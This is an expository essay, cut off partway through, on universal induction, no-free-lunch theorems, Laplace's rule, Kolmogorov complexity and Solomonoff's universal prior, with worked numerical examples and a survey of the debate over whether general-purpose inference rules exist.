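# Universal induction and general-purpose inference rules in low-entropy environments

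## Inference rules, entropy and compressibility

Universal induction is the attempt to find one procedure for learning from experience that works wherever there is something to learn. Most working procedures are narrower, as an actuary's mortality tables are, which predict deaths very well but can't predict rain. People usually get good predictions by studying one kind of data closely and building a rule around it. Theorists of universal induction think a method can be general while losing much less accuracy in each environment than people usually fear. Someone who must commit to a rule before seeing the data can choose either the rule that is best in one environment or a rule that does nearly as well there and also does well in every other environment with some order in it.

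Francois Chollet wrote that general intelligence does not exist, because every intelligent system is specialised to some problem. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky granted that no predictor beats chance across all conceivable worlds, but denied that this matters much in ours. He ranked four predictors of coin flips from least to most general: a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, an eighteenth-century counting rule, a human being, and Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that starts from a prior over all computable worlds. Each does well in more kinds of world than the one before it.

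Many people would dispute the ranking. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the establishment view among Bayesians, and a basic lesson of machine learning, is that every learner needs restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no general-purpose algorithm exists. These theorems state that all algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Without exact terms, it is hard to tell how far the two sides really disagree.

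### Rules, environments and the cost of a prediction

Observations can be represented as a string of 0s and 1s that arrive one at a time. An *inference rule* is any procedure that turns the symbols so far into probabilities for the next one. Sterkenburg calls this a predictor and defines it as a function from finite binary strings to probability distributions over {0, 1}. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that any inductive problem, including classification and curve-fitting, can be restated as sequence prediction, because people want past data to help them with what comes next.

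An *environment* is the process that generates the observations. Only its probabilities matter for the mathematics, so we can write it as a function μ that gives each finite binary string a probability. The empty string gets 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because the probability of seeing x splits between its two possible continuations. A fair coin gives every string of length n the probability 2^(−n).

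These two definitions describe nearly the same object. Multiplying the probabilities that a rule gives to successive symbols yields a probability for the whole string, and these string probabilities define an environment. Conversely, dividing μ(x1) by μ(x) gives the probability that the next symbol after x is 1, which turns the environment into a rule. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of a barrel with ten white and ten green balls. After M white and N green draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (10 − M)/(20 − M − N). This formula describes the barrel, and a gambler can equally well use it to predict the next draw. A rule tuned to an environment therefore uses that environment's own probabilities as its predictions.

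We score a rule by its *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 0.15 bits for 0.9, 3.32 bits for 0.1, and infinite for 0. The total loss on a string x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ is the environment that corresponds to the rule, because μ(x) is the product of the probabilities the rule assigned to the symbols of x.

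*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) relies on arithmetic coding, a standard technique that turns any probabilistic predictor into a lossless compressor. The compressed file is at most 2 bits longer than the predictor's total log loss in bits, so a predictor that does well on the data also compresses it well. Decompressing the file requires the predictor too.

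A rule's *regret* is its total loss minus that of a rival, or minus that of the best member of some comparison class. With log loss, it is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data with that rule instead of the rival. It is negative if the rival did worse.

### Three quantities called entropy

Writers on induction use the word "entropy" for several quantities that can differ. Claude Shannon's entropy, from 1948, is a property of a source. If the source emits outcome i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is the sum of pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ), which is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows all the probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that the best possible code for the source's messages has an average length between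 the entropy and the entropy plus one bit.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops, on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can run any program). It is defined for individual strings and doesn't involve probabilities. Ten thousand 1s in a row have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The first n digits of π also have low complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, put both at the order of log n bits, roughly the number needed to write down n. Changing the machine shifts every string's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, but a file compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound.

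*Organized Complexity* (2016) lists "algorithmic entropy" as one of several synonyms for Kolmogorov complexity. The shared name can be confusing, but there is a good reason for it, because Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy agree on average. For a long run of tosses of a biased coin, the complexity of the result is almost certainly close to the number of tosses times the Shannon entropy of one toss.

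Entropy and compressibility can differ greatly for individual strings. Grünwald and Vitányi imagine a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, but each message may be a long string with no short description. Conversely, estimating entropy from the statistics of π's digits would give a high figure, while *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) puts π's algorithmic information at zero, since the length of the program that prints N digits grows only with the logarithm of N.

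For inference rules, a *low-entropy environment* is one whose observations have enough regularity to fit into far fewer bits than their raw length. Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity that measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from outside. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* mixes the two senses: it replies to the theorems that people live in a "low-entropy universe", more ordered and predictable than one with its atoms in random places. It is not safe to treat the two senses as equivalent. A forum post, *does the telephone theorem give us a free lunch*, remarks that a maximum-entropy universe would look simpler to a large observer, because its temperature and density would be about the same everywhere. If so, high physical entropy could go together with very compressible observations. What physical law contributes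 to the success of induction is a separate question.

A general inference rule can gain something only if the observations themselves are compressible, even when the law behind them is simple. A fair coin follows about the simplest possible law, a program that always returns 1/2, but its tosses are as incompressible as any data can be. A general rule does no great harm in such an environment, but neither it nor any other rule can gain anything there.

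### Why most strings are incompressible

Compressible strings are rare. Shortening an n-bit string by at least k bits requires a program of at most n − k bits that prints it. There are 2^m bit strings of length m, so there are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, the fraction that can be shortened by at least k bits is below 2^(1−k), the bound that Goldblum and colleagues give.

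For k = 20 the bound is 2^(−19), or one string in 524,288, whatever the length n. Among million-bit files, fewer than two in a million can be shortened by even 20 bits. Better compression software would not change this, because the same count applies to every code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity, as Grünwald and Vitányi stress.

Inference rules face the same limit. The probabilities that a rule gives to all strings of length n add up to 1, so a rule that encodes some strings in fewer than n bits must use more than n bits for others. If every string is equally likely, no rule can expect to beat a permanent forecast of 50-50. MIRI accepts this but points out that a forecaster who started by treating all strings as equally likely would still say 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row, because on that assumption a thousand heads and then a tail is exactly as probable as a thousand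 and one heads. Hardly anybody reasons like that. The counting argument doesn't settle whether the strings that people actually meet are a fair sample of all strings or come mostly from the small compressible fraction. Goldblum and colleagues argue for the second, which is a claim about the world that counting can't establish.

### A worked comparison

The counting rule in Yudkowsky's list is *Laplace's rule of succession*, which Thomas Bayes devised. It gives the next symbol a probability of (ones + 1)/(trials + 2) of being a 1. The derivation in Arbital's dialogue uses a billiard table. Someone rolls a ball and marks where it stops, then rolls five more. Four stop to the left of the mark and one to the right. The six balls leave seven gaps into which the next ball could fall, all equally likely, and five of the gaps are to the left of the marked ball. The probability of another "left" is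 therefore 5/7, which is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2). For a coin, the rule follows from treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. With no data, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails a probability of 1/6.

The probability that Laplace's rule assigns to a string depends on how many 1s the string has, not on their order. For a string of n symbols with m ones, the probability is 1/((n + 1) × C(n, m)), where C(n, m) is the number of strings of length n with m ones. The total loss is therefore log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, m). One can read the first term as the number of bits needed to state how many 1s there are, and the second as the number needed to identify the string among all those with the same count.

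A tuned rule that always gives "1" a probability of 0.9 encodes 100 symbols with 90 ones in 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 = 46.9 bits, which is exactly 100 times the Shannon entropy of a coin with this bias. Laplace's rule needs 6.66 + 43.98 = 50.6 bits. With 50 ones, the tuned rule needs 50 × 0.152 + 50 × 3.322 = 173.7 bits, and Laplace's rule needs 6.66 + 96.35 = 103.0 bits.

| 100 symbols with | Always 0.9 | Laplace's rule | Always 0.5 |
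|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ones | 46.9 bits | 50.6 bits | 100 bits |
| 50 ones | 173.7 bits | 103.0 bits | 100 bits |
| 10 ones | 300.5 bits | 50.6 bits | 100 bits |

The general rule uses about 4 more bits than the tuned rule in the tuned rule's own environment, but about 71 fewer if the coin is fair and 250 fewer if the bias is reversed. The tuned rule uses fewer bits only when the number of 1s is between 83 and 96.

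A person who knows the coin's bias is better off with the tuned rule, since Laplace's general rule would add 4 bits of loss with no benefit. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks only the first two rows of the table can happen and wants the lowest expected loss. The tuned rule is then the better choice only if the forecaster's confidence in 90 ones is above about 95 percent. The required confidence rises with the length of the data, because the extra loss from using Laplace's rule when the tuned bias is right grows with the logarithm of the length, while the extra loss from using a wrong bias grows in proportion to the length. At 1,000 symbols in the same proportions, Laplace's rule loses about 5.4 bits in the first case and saves about 732 in the second, so the required confidence is over 99 percent.

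The small loss from using Laplace's rule can matter more than its size suggests, because much of it tends to fall at the very beginning, before the counts have built up. If the string opens with three 1s, the rule is already 1.5 bits behind a predictor that knows the bias. Log loss weights early and late bits equally, but in practice early predictions sometimes matter more. MIRI notes that built-in knowledge of the bias is worth little unless the first few flips matter a great deal for survival.

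A more serious limitation of Laplace's rule is that it ignores the order of the symbols. The string 101010…, continued to 100 symbols, has 50 ones, so the rule needs 103.0 bits to encode it, the same as for any other string of that length with 50 ones and 3 bits more than a permanent forecast of 50-50. A child could continue the pattern, and a rule that starts at 1/2 and then gives a probability of 0.99 to a change of symbol needs only 2.4 bits. Yudkowsky uses the same pattern, in heads and tails, to show that Laplace's rule is far from the most general one possible.

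One can repair the rule by keeping separate Laplace counts for symbols that follow a 1 and those that follow a 0, which shortens the encoding of the alternating string to about 12 bits. On 100100100…, the repaired rule still uses about 1 bit for each of two symbols in every three, because a preceding 0 could be either the first or the second 0 in the repeating block. Conditioning on more preceding symbols would fix this but still miss other patterns. Each extension also lengthens the encoding of strings that lack the new pattern, because the rule has to estimate more frequencies from the same data.

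A claim that a rule is general is incomplete without a *model class*, the set of environments or rival rules against which the claim holds. If the class contains all rules that stick to one fixed probability, Laplace's rule has a regret of at most log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, on every string of 100 symbols, measured against the best rule in the class picked with hindsight. On the alternating string its regret is only 3 bits. If the class also includes the rule that expects a change each time, the regret of Laplace's rule on that same string is about 101 bits.

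## The case that good inference rules are local

A guarantee of generality is always relative to a model class, which somebody has to choose. People who believe that good inference rules are local think this choice largely determines how well a rule performs, and that only knowledge of the subject can guide it. On their view, chemists infer well because of what they know about chemicals and actuaries because of what they know about deaths, and no single method explains the success of both. A famous theorem supports this view. So does evidence from scientific practice and forecasting contests, which would still count if the theorem turned out to be irrelevant.

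### A no-free-lunch theorem on five points

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with their correct labels and must then label new ones. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that all such programs have the same average accuracy on unseen examples when the average is taken over every possible way of labelling them.

Suppose there are five examples, A, B, C, D and E, each with a true label of 0 or 1. The learner sees that A, B and C are all labelled 1 and has to guess the labels of D and E. There are four possible completions, and the theorem gives them equal weight.

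| True labels of D and E | Guess 1, 1 | Guess 0, 0 | Guess 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 right | 0 right | 1 right |
| 1, 0 | 1 right | 1 right | 2 right |
| 0, 1 | 1 right | 1 right | 0 right |
| 0, 0 | 0 right | 2 right | 1 right |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The guess 1, 1 continues the pattern and the guess 0, 0 breaks it, but both get half the labels right on average, as does the remaining guess, 0, 1. This is because each unseen example is 1 in two of the completions and 0 in the other two. The same is true whatever labels the learner saw and however it reached its guess, so the result also holds on average over all 32 labellings of the five examples.

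*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the exact general statement. The theorem covers any finite or countable set of possible examples, occurring with any frequencies. Labels may be partly random, with each example having its own probability of being labelled 1. The theorem averages over these probabilities, treating each as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Every learner then has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on examples outside its training sample, however large the sample is.

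In the theorem, learners are scored by how many errors they make, regardless of how confident they were. Under log loss, the learners no longer score equally, but the best one always forecasts 50-50 and so learns nothing from the data.

*Cross-validation*, the standard way of choosing between learning methods, trains each method on part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. Anti-cross-validation would keep the one that makes the most errors, and according to Wolpert it has just as much formal justification. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he imagines two scientists who use different procedures to choose from the same fixed set of learning algorithms. Each scientist amounts to a learning algorithm, so the theorem covers them too, and there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. Wolpert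 expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up. In effect, a learner succeeds to the extent that the labellings it favours match those that actually occur, and nothing in the learner alone can guarantee a match.

The textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David reaches a conclusion about individual problems rather than an average over all of them. For every learner that sees at most half of the possible examples, there is a problem on which its expected error over all examples, seen and unseen, is at least 1/4, even though another learner solves the same problem perfectly. In the five-point case, whatever a learner guesses for D and E, the true labels could be the reverse, so it would get both wrong while a learner that favoured the true labelling from the start would get both right. Only the proof uses an average over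 problems, which is where the 1/4 comes from. If half the examples are unseen and a learner gets half of those wrong on average, its average error over all examples is 1/4, and its error on some problem must be at least as high as that average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe two similar results for sequence prediction, which Gordon Belot proved in 2021 for computable rules under several definitions of good performance. Every such rule has an "evil twin", a rule that performs well only in environments where the original does not. Every such rule also has a superior, which performs well wherever the original does and in some other environments. Some rules are therefore more general than others, as Yudkowsky's ranking of coin predictors requires, but no computable rule is the most general.

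### Norton's material theory

The philosopher of science John Norton reaches a local view of induction without this mathematics. *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) starts from two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some As are Bs, therefore all As are Bs", but chemists rely on the bismuth inference without hesitation, and nobody should rely on the wax one.

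Norton thinks the difference lies in chemistry. Samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, and this fact licenses the step from a few samples of bismuth to all of them. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so there is no corresponding fact about wax. He calls the licensing fact the *material postulate* of an induction. It also determines how strong the induction is. Some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points, so chemists can say only that samples are "generally" uniform. The fact licenses the induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it.

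Norton's opponents hold *formal theories*, which supply a universal template for good inductions. Norton counts Bayesianism among them, since it provides a template into which people insert their degrees of belief. The natural way to fix the wax problem is to add a condition to the template, such as that the As must form a uniform class. But without mentioning bismuth or wax, the template's defenders can say only that a class is uniform if the template works for it, which is circular. Norton argues that every universal principle of induction fails. John Stuart Mill's principle that the course of nature is uniform is too vague to justify any inference, because the world is uniform only in a few special respects. Bertrand Russell was more specific and included a postulate that rules out action at a distance, which oddly implies that induction would be impossible in any universe that had it.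 Norton concludes that "all induction is local".

Norton also applies the argument to more sophisticated methods. Many scientists count a theory as confirmed when it entails the evidence. By that standard, a triangle whose angles add up to 180 degrees would confirm the conjunction of Euclidean geometry and Freudian psychology. People see at once that the measurement has nothing to do with Freud but bears on parallel lines. He traces this judgement to the factual assumption that space has the same curvature everywhere, which connects triangles to parallels.

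The obvious worry is where the licensing facts come from. If chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, that induction needed a licensing fact of its own, and so on without end. In his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton grants that "something like a regress" threatens his theory and that he has to deal with it. In his 2003 paper, he argues that the theory escapes David Hume's problem of justifying induction because it no longer separates an inference's form from its factual content. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that the theory can escape the problem. But the regress is a difficulty for every account of induction, so it gives no reason to prefer a universal template.

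### Simple rules that beat a more flexible method

Psychologists who study *ecological rationality* ask which simple rules work in which environments. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, contrast this approach with traditional views of rationality, which posit general-purpose mechanisms based on logic or optimisation. They think real minds use an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, each of which exploits the structure of some environments.

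*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes one such rule, *take-the-best*. Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities has more people. The cues include whether each city has a soccer team in the major league. Take-the-best ranks the cues by how often each has been right in cases where the cities differed on it. It then goes down the list until it reaches a cue on which the two cities differ, picks the city that the cue favours, and ignores everything else. The paper's tests mainly compared it with multiple regression, the standard tool in social science, which gives every cue a weight chosen to best fit the known data.

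Gigerenzer's group expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate than regression, and experienced decision theorists in their audiences guessed it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. No one bet on take-the-best, but it was more accurate. It was also more accurate on average over 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, in which each method learned from one part of the data and then predicted the rest. Regression fitted the known data better but predicted the new data worse. It also used 7.7 cues per decision on average, against 2.4 for take-the-best. Another simple rule, tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally, also beat regression.

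The explanation is that regression overfits. It has to estimate a weight for each cue, and when data are scarce the estimates fit chance patterns in the sample. A rule that never estimates weights can't overfit in this way. Laplace's rule had the same problem on a smaller scale when it kept separate counts for more and more contexts. Early work found that tallying does well when the cues predict the outcome only moderately, when there are at most ten objects per cue, and when the cues are correlated. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that such conditions are not rare in natural environments.

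The evidence against flexible methods in general is weaker than the evidence against regression. Other simulations of the city task tested take-the-best against neural networks, decision trees and methods that compare each case with stored examples. Take-the-best again did well, but not noticeably better than these methods. Its advantage seems clearest when there are few cases to learn from.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

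In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this question, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and that chess shows how specialised they are, since people lack the memory to search many lines of play and machines beat them easily. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

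Hassabis conceded part of the no-free-lunch argument, writing that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the data it is learning from. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

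Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author (2026) argue for specialisation at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny that humans are general in either sense. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, which nobody can do. Even if brains could in principle compute anything, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and their blind spots keep them from noticing the rest. Even Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, is good at chess only by human standards.

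Their main argument is that a system that puts a finite amount of energy into a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share then approaches zero. They add evidence from biology, where adapting to one niche often makes an organism perform worse in another, and from machine learning, where training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. AlphaFold, a system built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, achieved dramatic gains. They doubt that a machine that handled both protein folding and laundry folding could match a specialist at either, unless it developed specialised internal parts.

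Neither side quite addresses the kind of generality that universal induction offers. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because "enough time, memory and data" puts no limit on how far a general system may lag behind a tuned one. Goldfeder and colleagues set theirs too high by measuring generality against all possible functions, most of which have no learnable structure. Their resource argument also assumes that the tasks share the energy equally and have nothing in common. Laplace's rule is a small counterexample, since it performs nearly as well as each of infinitely many fixed-probability predictors.

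Goldfeder and colleagues propose something closer to the generalist view than their title suggests. They want researchers to judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a program learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. They say this works on "any data that contain exploitable internal structure", which is close to a description of a general inference rule for low-entropy environments. They may well be right that finished systems should specialise, but a single general learning method could produce all the specialists. They accept that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system.

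### What the uniform average assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues twice cite the no-free-lunch theorem as mathematical support. The theorem averages uniformly over all labellings, which amounts to assuming that every unseen label is an independent, fair coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that in 1995 Rao and colleagues called this assumption the very definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that learning methods are equally good in any other universe.

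Wolpert anticipated the objection and agreed that the real world is probably not uniform and that some algorithms do better in practice. But he argued that, among all the ways to weight the possible worlds, as many favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A. He concluded that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument still relies on a uniform average, now taken over weightings instead of worlds. They also argue that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he claimed that all algorithms are equivalent, and that he never justified the assumption behind this claim. They see no reason to accept that learning problems are drawn from a probability distribution at all.

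Yudkowsky makes a different argument in his note on Arbital. If one of the theorems ruled out general machine intelligence, it would also rule out human intelligence, since a brain is also a physical system. This works against anyone who uses the theorems to deny that machines could be as general as people, but it has less force against LeCun, who thinks people aren't general either. Yudkowsky does think some no-free-lunch theorems hold in the real world, and he counts the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids perpetual motion, as one of them.

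Goldblum and colleagues make the link between randomness and unlearnability exact. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns n examples whose labels come at random from C equally likely classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies this inequality, which they write in natural logarithms and which reads as follows in bits:

average log loss of p ≥ log₂ C − (1/n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

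Here K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The term log₂ C is the loss from pure guessing, so the theorem limits how far any classifier can improve on guessing.

The proof combines two facts from the previous section. A classifier with a low log loss provides a short code for the labels. Adding a description of the classifier, and a little extra to mark where that description ends, gives a complete description of the labels for anyone who has the examples. Its length can't be less than the labels' complexity. But random labels are almost always nearly incompressible. With probability at least 1 − δ, their complexity exceeds n log₂ C − log₂(1/δ) − 3 bits. When it does, a short classifier must have a high loss, because otherwise the classifier and the code would together give a short description of the labels.

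With a million examples, two classes, a 10,000-bit classifier, and δ equal to one in a million, the bracket comes to about 10,047 bits plus the constant. Dividing by a million gives about 0.01, so the classifier loses at least about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 for guessing. The limit applies even if someone picks the classifier after seeing all the labels. Only a classifier that grows with the data can do much better, for instance by storing the labels in a list, which would be useless for new examples.

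Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the common structure of real data sets removes the limits set by the no-free-lunch theorems. Their theorem shows only that data must be compressible for a short classifier to do well, not that every compressible data set is learnable. For example, a short program can turn a short key into labels that look random, and a learner without the key may have no practical way to find the pattern.

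The version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also holds for compressible data, at least in the analogous form for sequences. Hilary Putnam found the construction in 1963. For any computable inference rule, it generates a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability. The rule therefore loses at least 1 bit per symbol forever. The sequence is still very compressible, because a program can generate it by running the rule and choosing the less probable symbol each time. If the rule occupies 10,000 bits, then a million symbols of the sequence have a description not much longer than 10,000 bits, while the rule loses at least a million bits. Solomonoff induction avoids this failure only because no program can compute it. Any rule that people can actually run will fail in some low-entropy environments. These environments are peculiar, since each has to simulate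 the rule to make it fail, but they show that no computable rule can literally do well wherever there is structure.

### What remains of the theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald set aside the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but keep the weaker claim that there is no universal *data-only* learning algorithm. A data-only algorithm draws conclusions from observations alone. Every such algorithm has an inductive bias that makes it fail on some problems that another algorithm would solve.

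Many standard methods, however, need a model as well as data. The model carries the user's assumptions about the problem. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, takes a list of candidate classifiers and returns the one with the fewest errors on the data. Bayesian methods take a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that one can sensibly ask whether such a method makes good use of whatever model it is given, but not whether it is justified in all circumstances.

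If the examples are independent draws from one source, theorems show a clear sense in which standard methods are better than their opposites. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples, has an expected error at most √(ln N / 2n) above the best candidate's, where N is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the methods it chooses between, and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst of them.

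These guarantees are consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which makes the standard method and its opposite equally good on average, because under the uniform average the best and the worst candidates both have an error rate close to 1/2. The standard method still finds the best candidate, but that candidate is hardly better than guessing. The opposite method can do better only where the possible gain is tiny. The guarantees also count examples the learner has already seen, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this makes almost no difference in many realistic cases. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally frequent, and fewer than a million examples, including the seen examples changes the error rate by less than about one in a million.

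The localist is thus right that assumptions have to come from somewhere, but the theorems don't show that they must be narrow. The bound for empirical risk minimisation grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Replacing a million candidates with a million million raises it from 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so a user who is unsure of the subject can reasonably use a much longer list. Deep learning makes it harder to separate method from assumptions, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit. A large neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so choosing one assumes very little, and the useful bias seems to come from how the training procedure searches among those functions.

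### How much of the local case survives

Objections to the uniform average don't apply to Norton's argument, because he never averages over possible worlds. He claims that observations alone can't justify a conclusion, which agrees with the part of the theorems that Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. They disagree with his rejection of every formal scheme of induction, including a Bayesian one that takes local assumptions as an input.

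Norton's own example suggests that he goes too far here. Suppose that chemists have tested twenty elements and found each uniform in its melting point, and have tested twenty substances with generic names like "wax" and found only three uniform. Laplace's rule then gives the next element a probability of 21/22 of being uniform, and the next generic substance 4/22. The same formal rule supports a strong induction about bismuth and a weak one about wax because the data on other substances differ. Norton could reply that the rule needs substances to be divided into elements and mixtures first, and that chemistry supplied the division. A more general rule could try many divisions and keep those that predict well, but it would need some initial weighting of them, so Norton's regress of facts would become a regress of priors. He is right that an assumption always remains, but it doesn't follow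 that the assumption must be a fact about one domain, since it might be as weak as a preference for short descriptions.

Gigerenzer's results also hold, since they come from real data sets with plenty of structure. They show that a more flexible method can predict worse when data are scarce. They are less convincing as evidence for locality. Take-the-best beat regression on average across tasks from four sciences, so it looks like a fairly general rule with a strong preference for simplicity. The regression it beat also had no penalty for complicated weights, which makes it a poor representative of general methods.

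A fairer comparison would be with a procedure that tries take-the-best, tallying and regression on part of the data and keeps whichever best predicts the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantee for this kind of selection limits its expected excess error, relative to the best of the methods when each trains on half the data, to √(ln m / n), where m is the number of methods and n the number of examples. For three methods and 5,000 independent examples, the limit is 1.5 percentage points. For fifty examples it is 15, which is too high to be reassuring. The actual excess may be much smaller, but with so few examples a person who already knows that take-the-best suits the task has good reason to use it without testing the other methods.

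## Solomonoff induction as a prior over all computable worlds

Laplace's rule predicts almost as well as any rule that uses a fixed probability, but it can't learn an alternating pattern. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a rule with the same kind of guarantee for a far larger class of models, which includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Roughly, the rule runs all possible programs, drops those that contradict the data, and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to shorter programs. No real computer could do this, but one can prove how well the rule would predict.

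Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, places Solomonoff's proposal in a long line of attempts to turn inductive reasoning into calculation, from Leibniz to Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic aimed to compute how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He distinguishes a *universally reliable* method, which predicts almost as well as someone who knows the process behind the data, from a *universally optimal* one, which predicts almost as well as any other method, whatever the data turn out to be. Because environments and inference rules are nearly the same mathematical objects, one short inequality gives Solomonoff's rule a version of both properties.

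### Feeding a machine with coin tosses

The construction uses a *monotone machine*. It reads its input tape and writes its output tape only from left to right, and it has as much working memory as it needs. It can't erase its output, so further input can only extend it. A universal monotone machine can imitate any other monotone machine after reading that machine's description.

Suppose someone fills the input tape with fair coin tosses. Most inputs produce nothing of interest, but some begin with a working program. The universal probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. A given program of ℓ bits appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

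M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing any bits from its end would stop it from producing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of useless bits that could follow it.

The weights work as probabilities only if no program is the beginning of another. Arbital's dialogue points out that if every string of bits were a program, "0" and "1" would each have weight 1/2 and "01" would have 1/4, which already adds up to 1.25. Each further length would add another 1 to the total, because there are 2^n strings of length n with weight 2^(−n) each. A *prefix-free* code prevents this by ruling out "01110" as a program if "0111" is one. Each program's weight is the probability that a sequence of coin tosses begins with it, and no sequence can begin with two different programs,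 so the weights add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). The minimal programs for a given x meet the condition automatically, since a program that extends another one isn't minimal.

A toy machine shows how the sum works. If the input begins with 0, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output. If it begins with 10, the machine prints 1s forever. If it begins with 110, the machine prints 101010… forever, and if it begins with 111, the machine prints nothing. The string 1111 can come from the program 01111, with weight 1/32, or from the program 10, with weight 1/4, so its probability is 9/32. The probability of 11111 is 1/64 + 1/4 = 17/64. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a probability of 17/18 that the symbol after 1111 is another 1. After 1010, the same calculation gives 9/10 for a 1. Only the copying programs can produce 1001, so the probability that the next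 symbol is a 1 is 1/2.

The general prediction formula is

probability of a 1 after x = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

This is ordinary conditioning. Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. The formula divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) because some of the probability in M(x) belongs to programs that print nothing after x. In the toy machine, the first symbol is a 1 with probability 5/8 and a 0 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/8 belongs to inputs that print nothing. On a universal machine this can happen at any point, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Lattimore and Hutter note that there are other ways to correct for the missing probability, but they find this one the most attractive, and Solomonoff defended it himself.

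### The same prior as a mixture of environments

The toy machine's probabilities are also those of a mixture of three environments: a fair coin with weight 1/2, an endless run of 1s with weight 1/4, and the alternating sequence with weight 1/8. The fair coin is included because copying random bits is equivalent to tossing one. The string 1111 therefore gets probability 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/4 = 9/32, as before.

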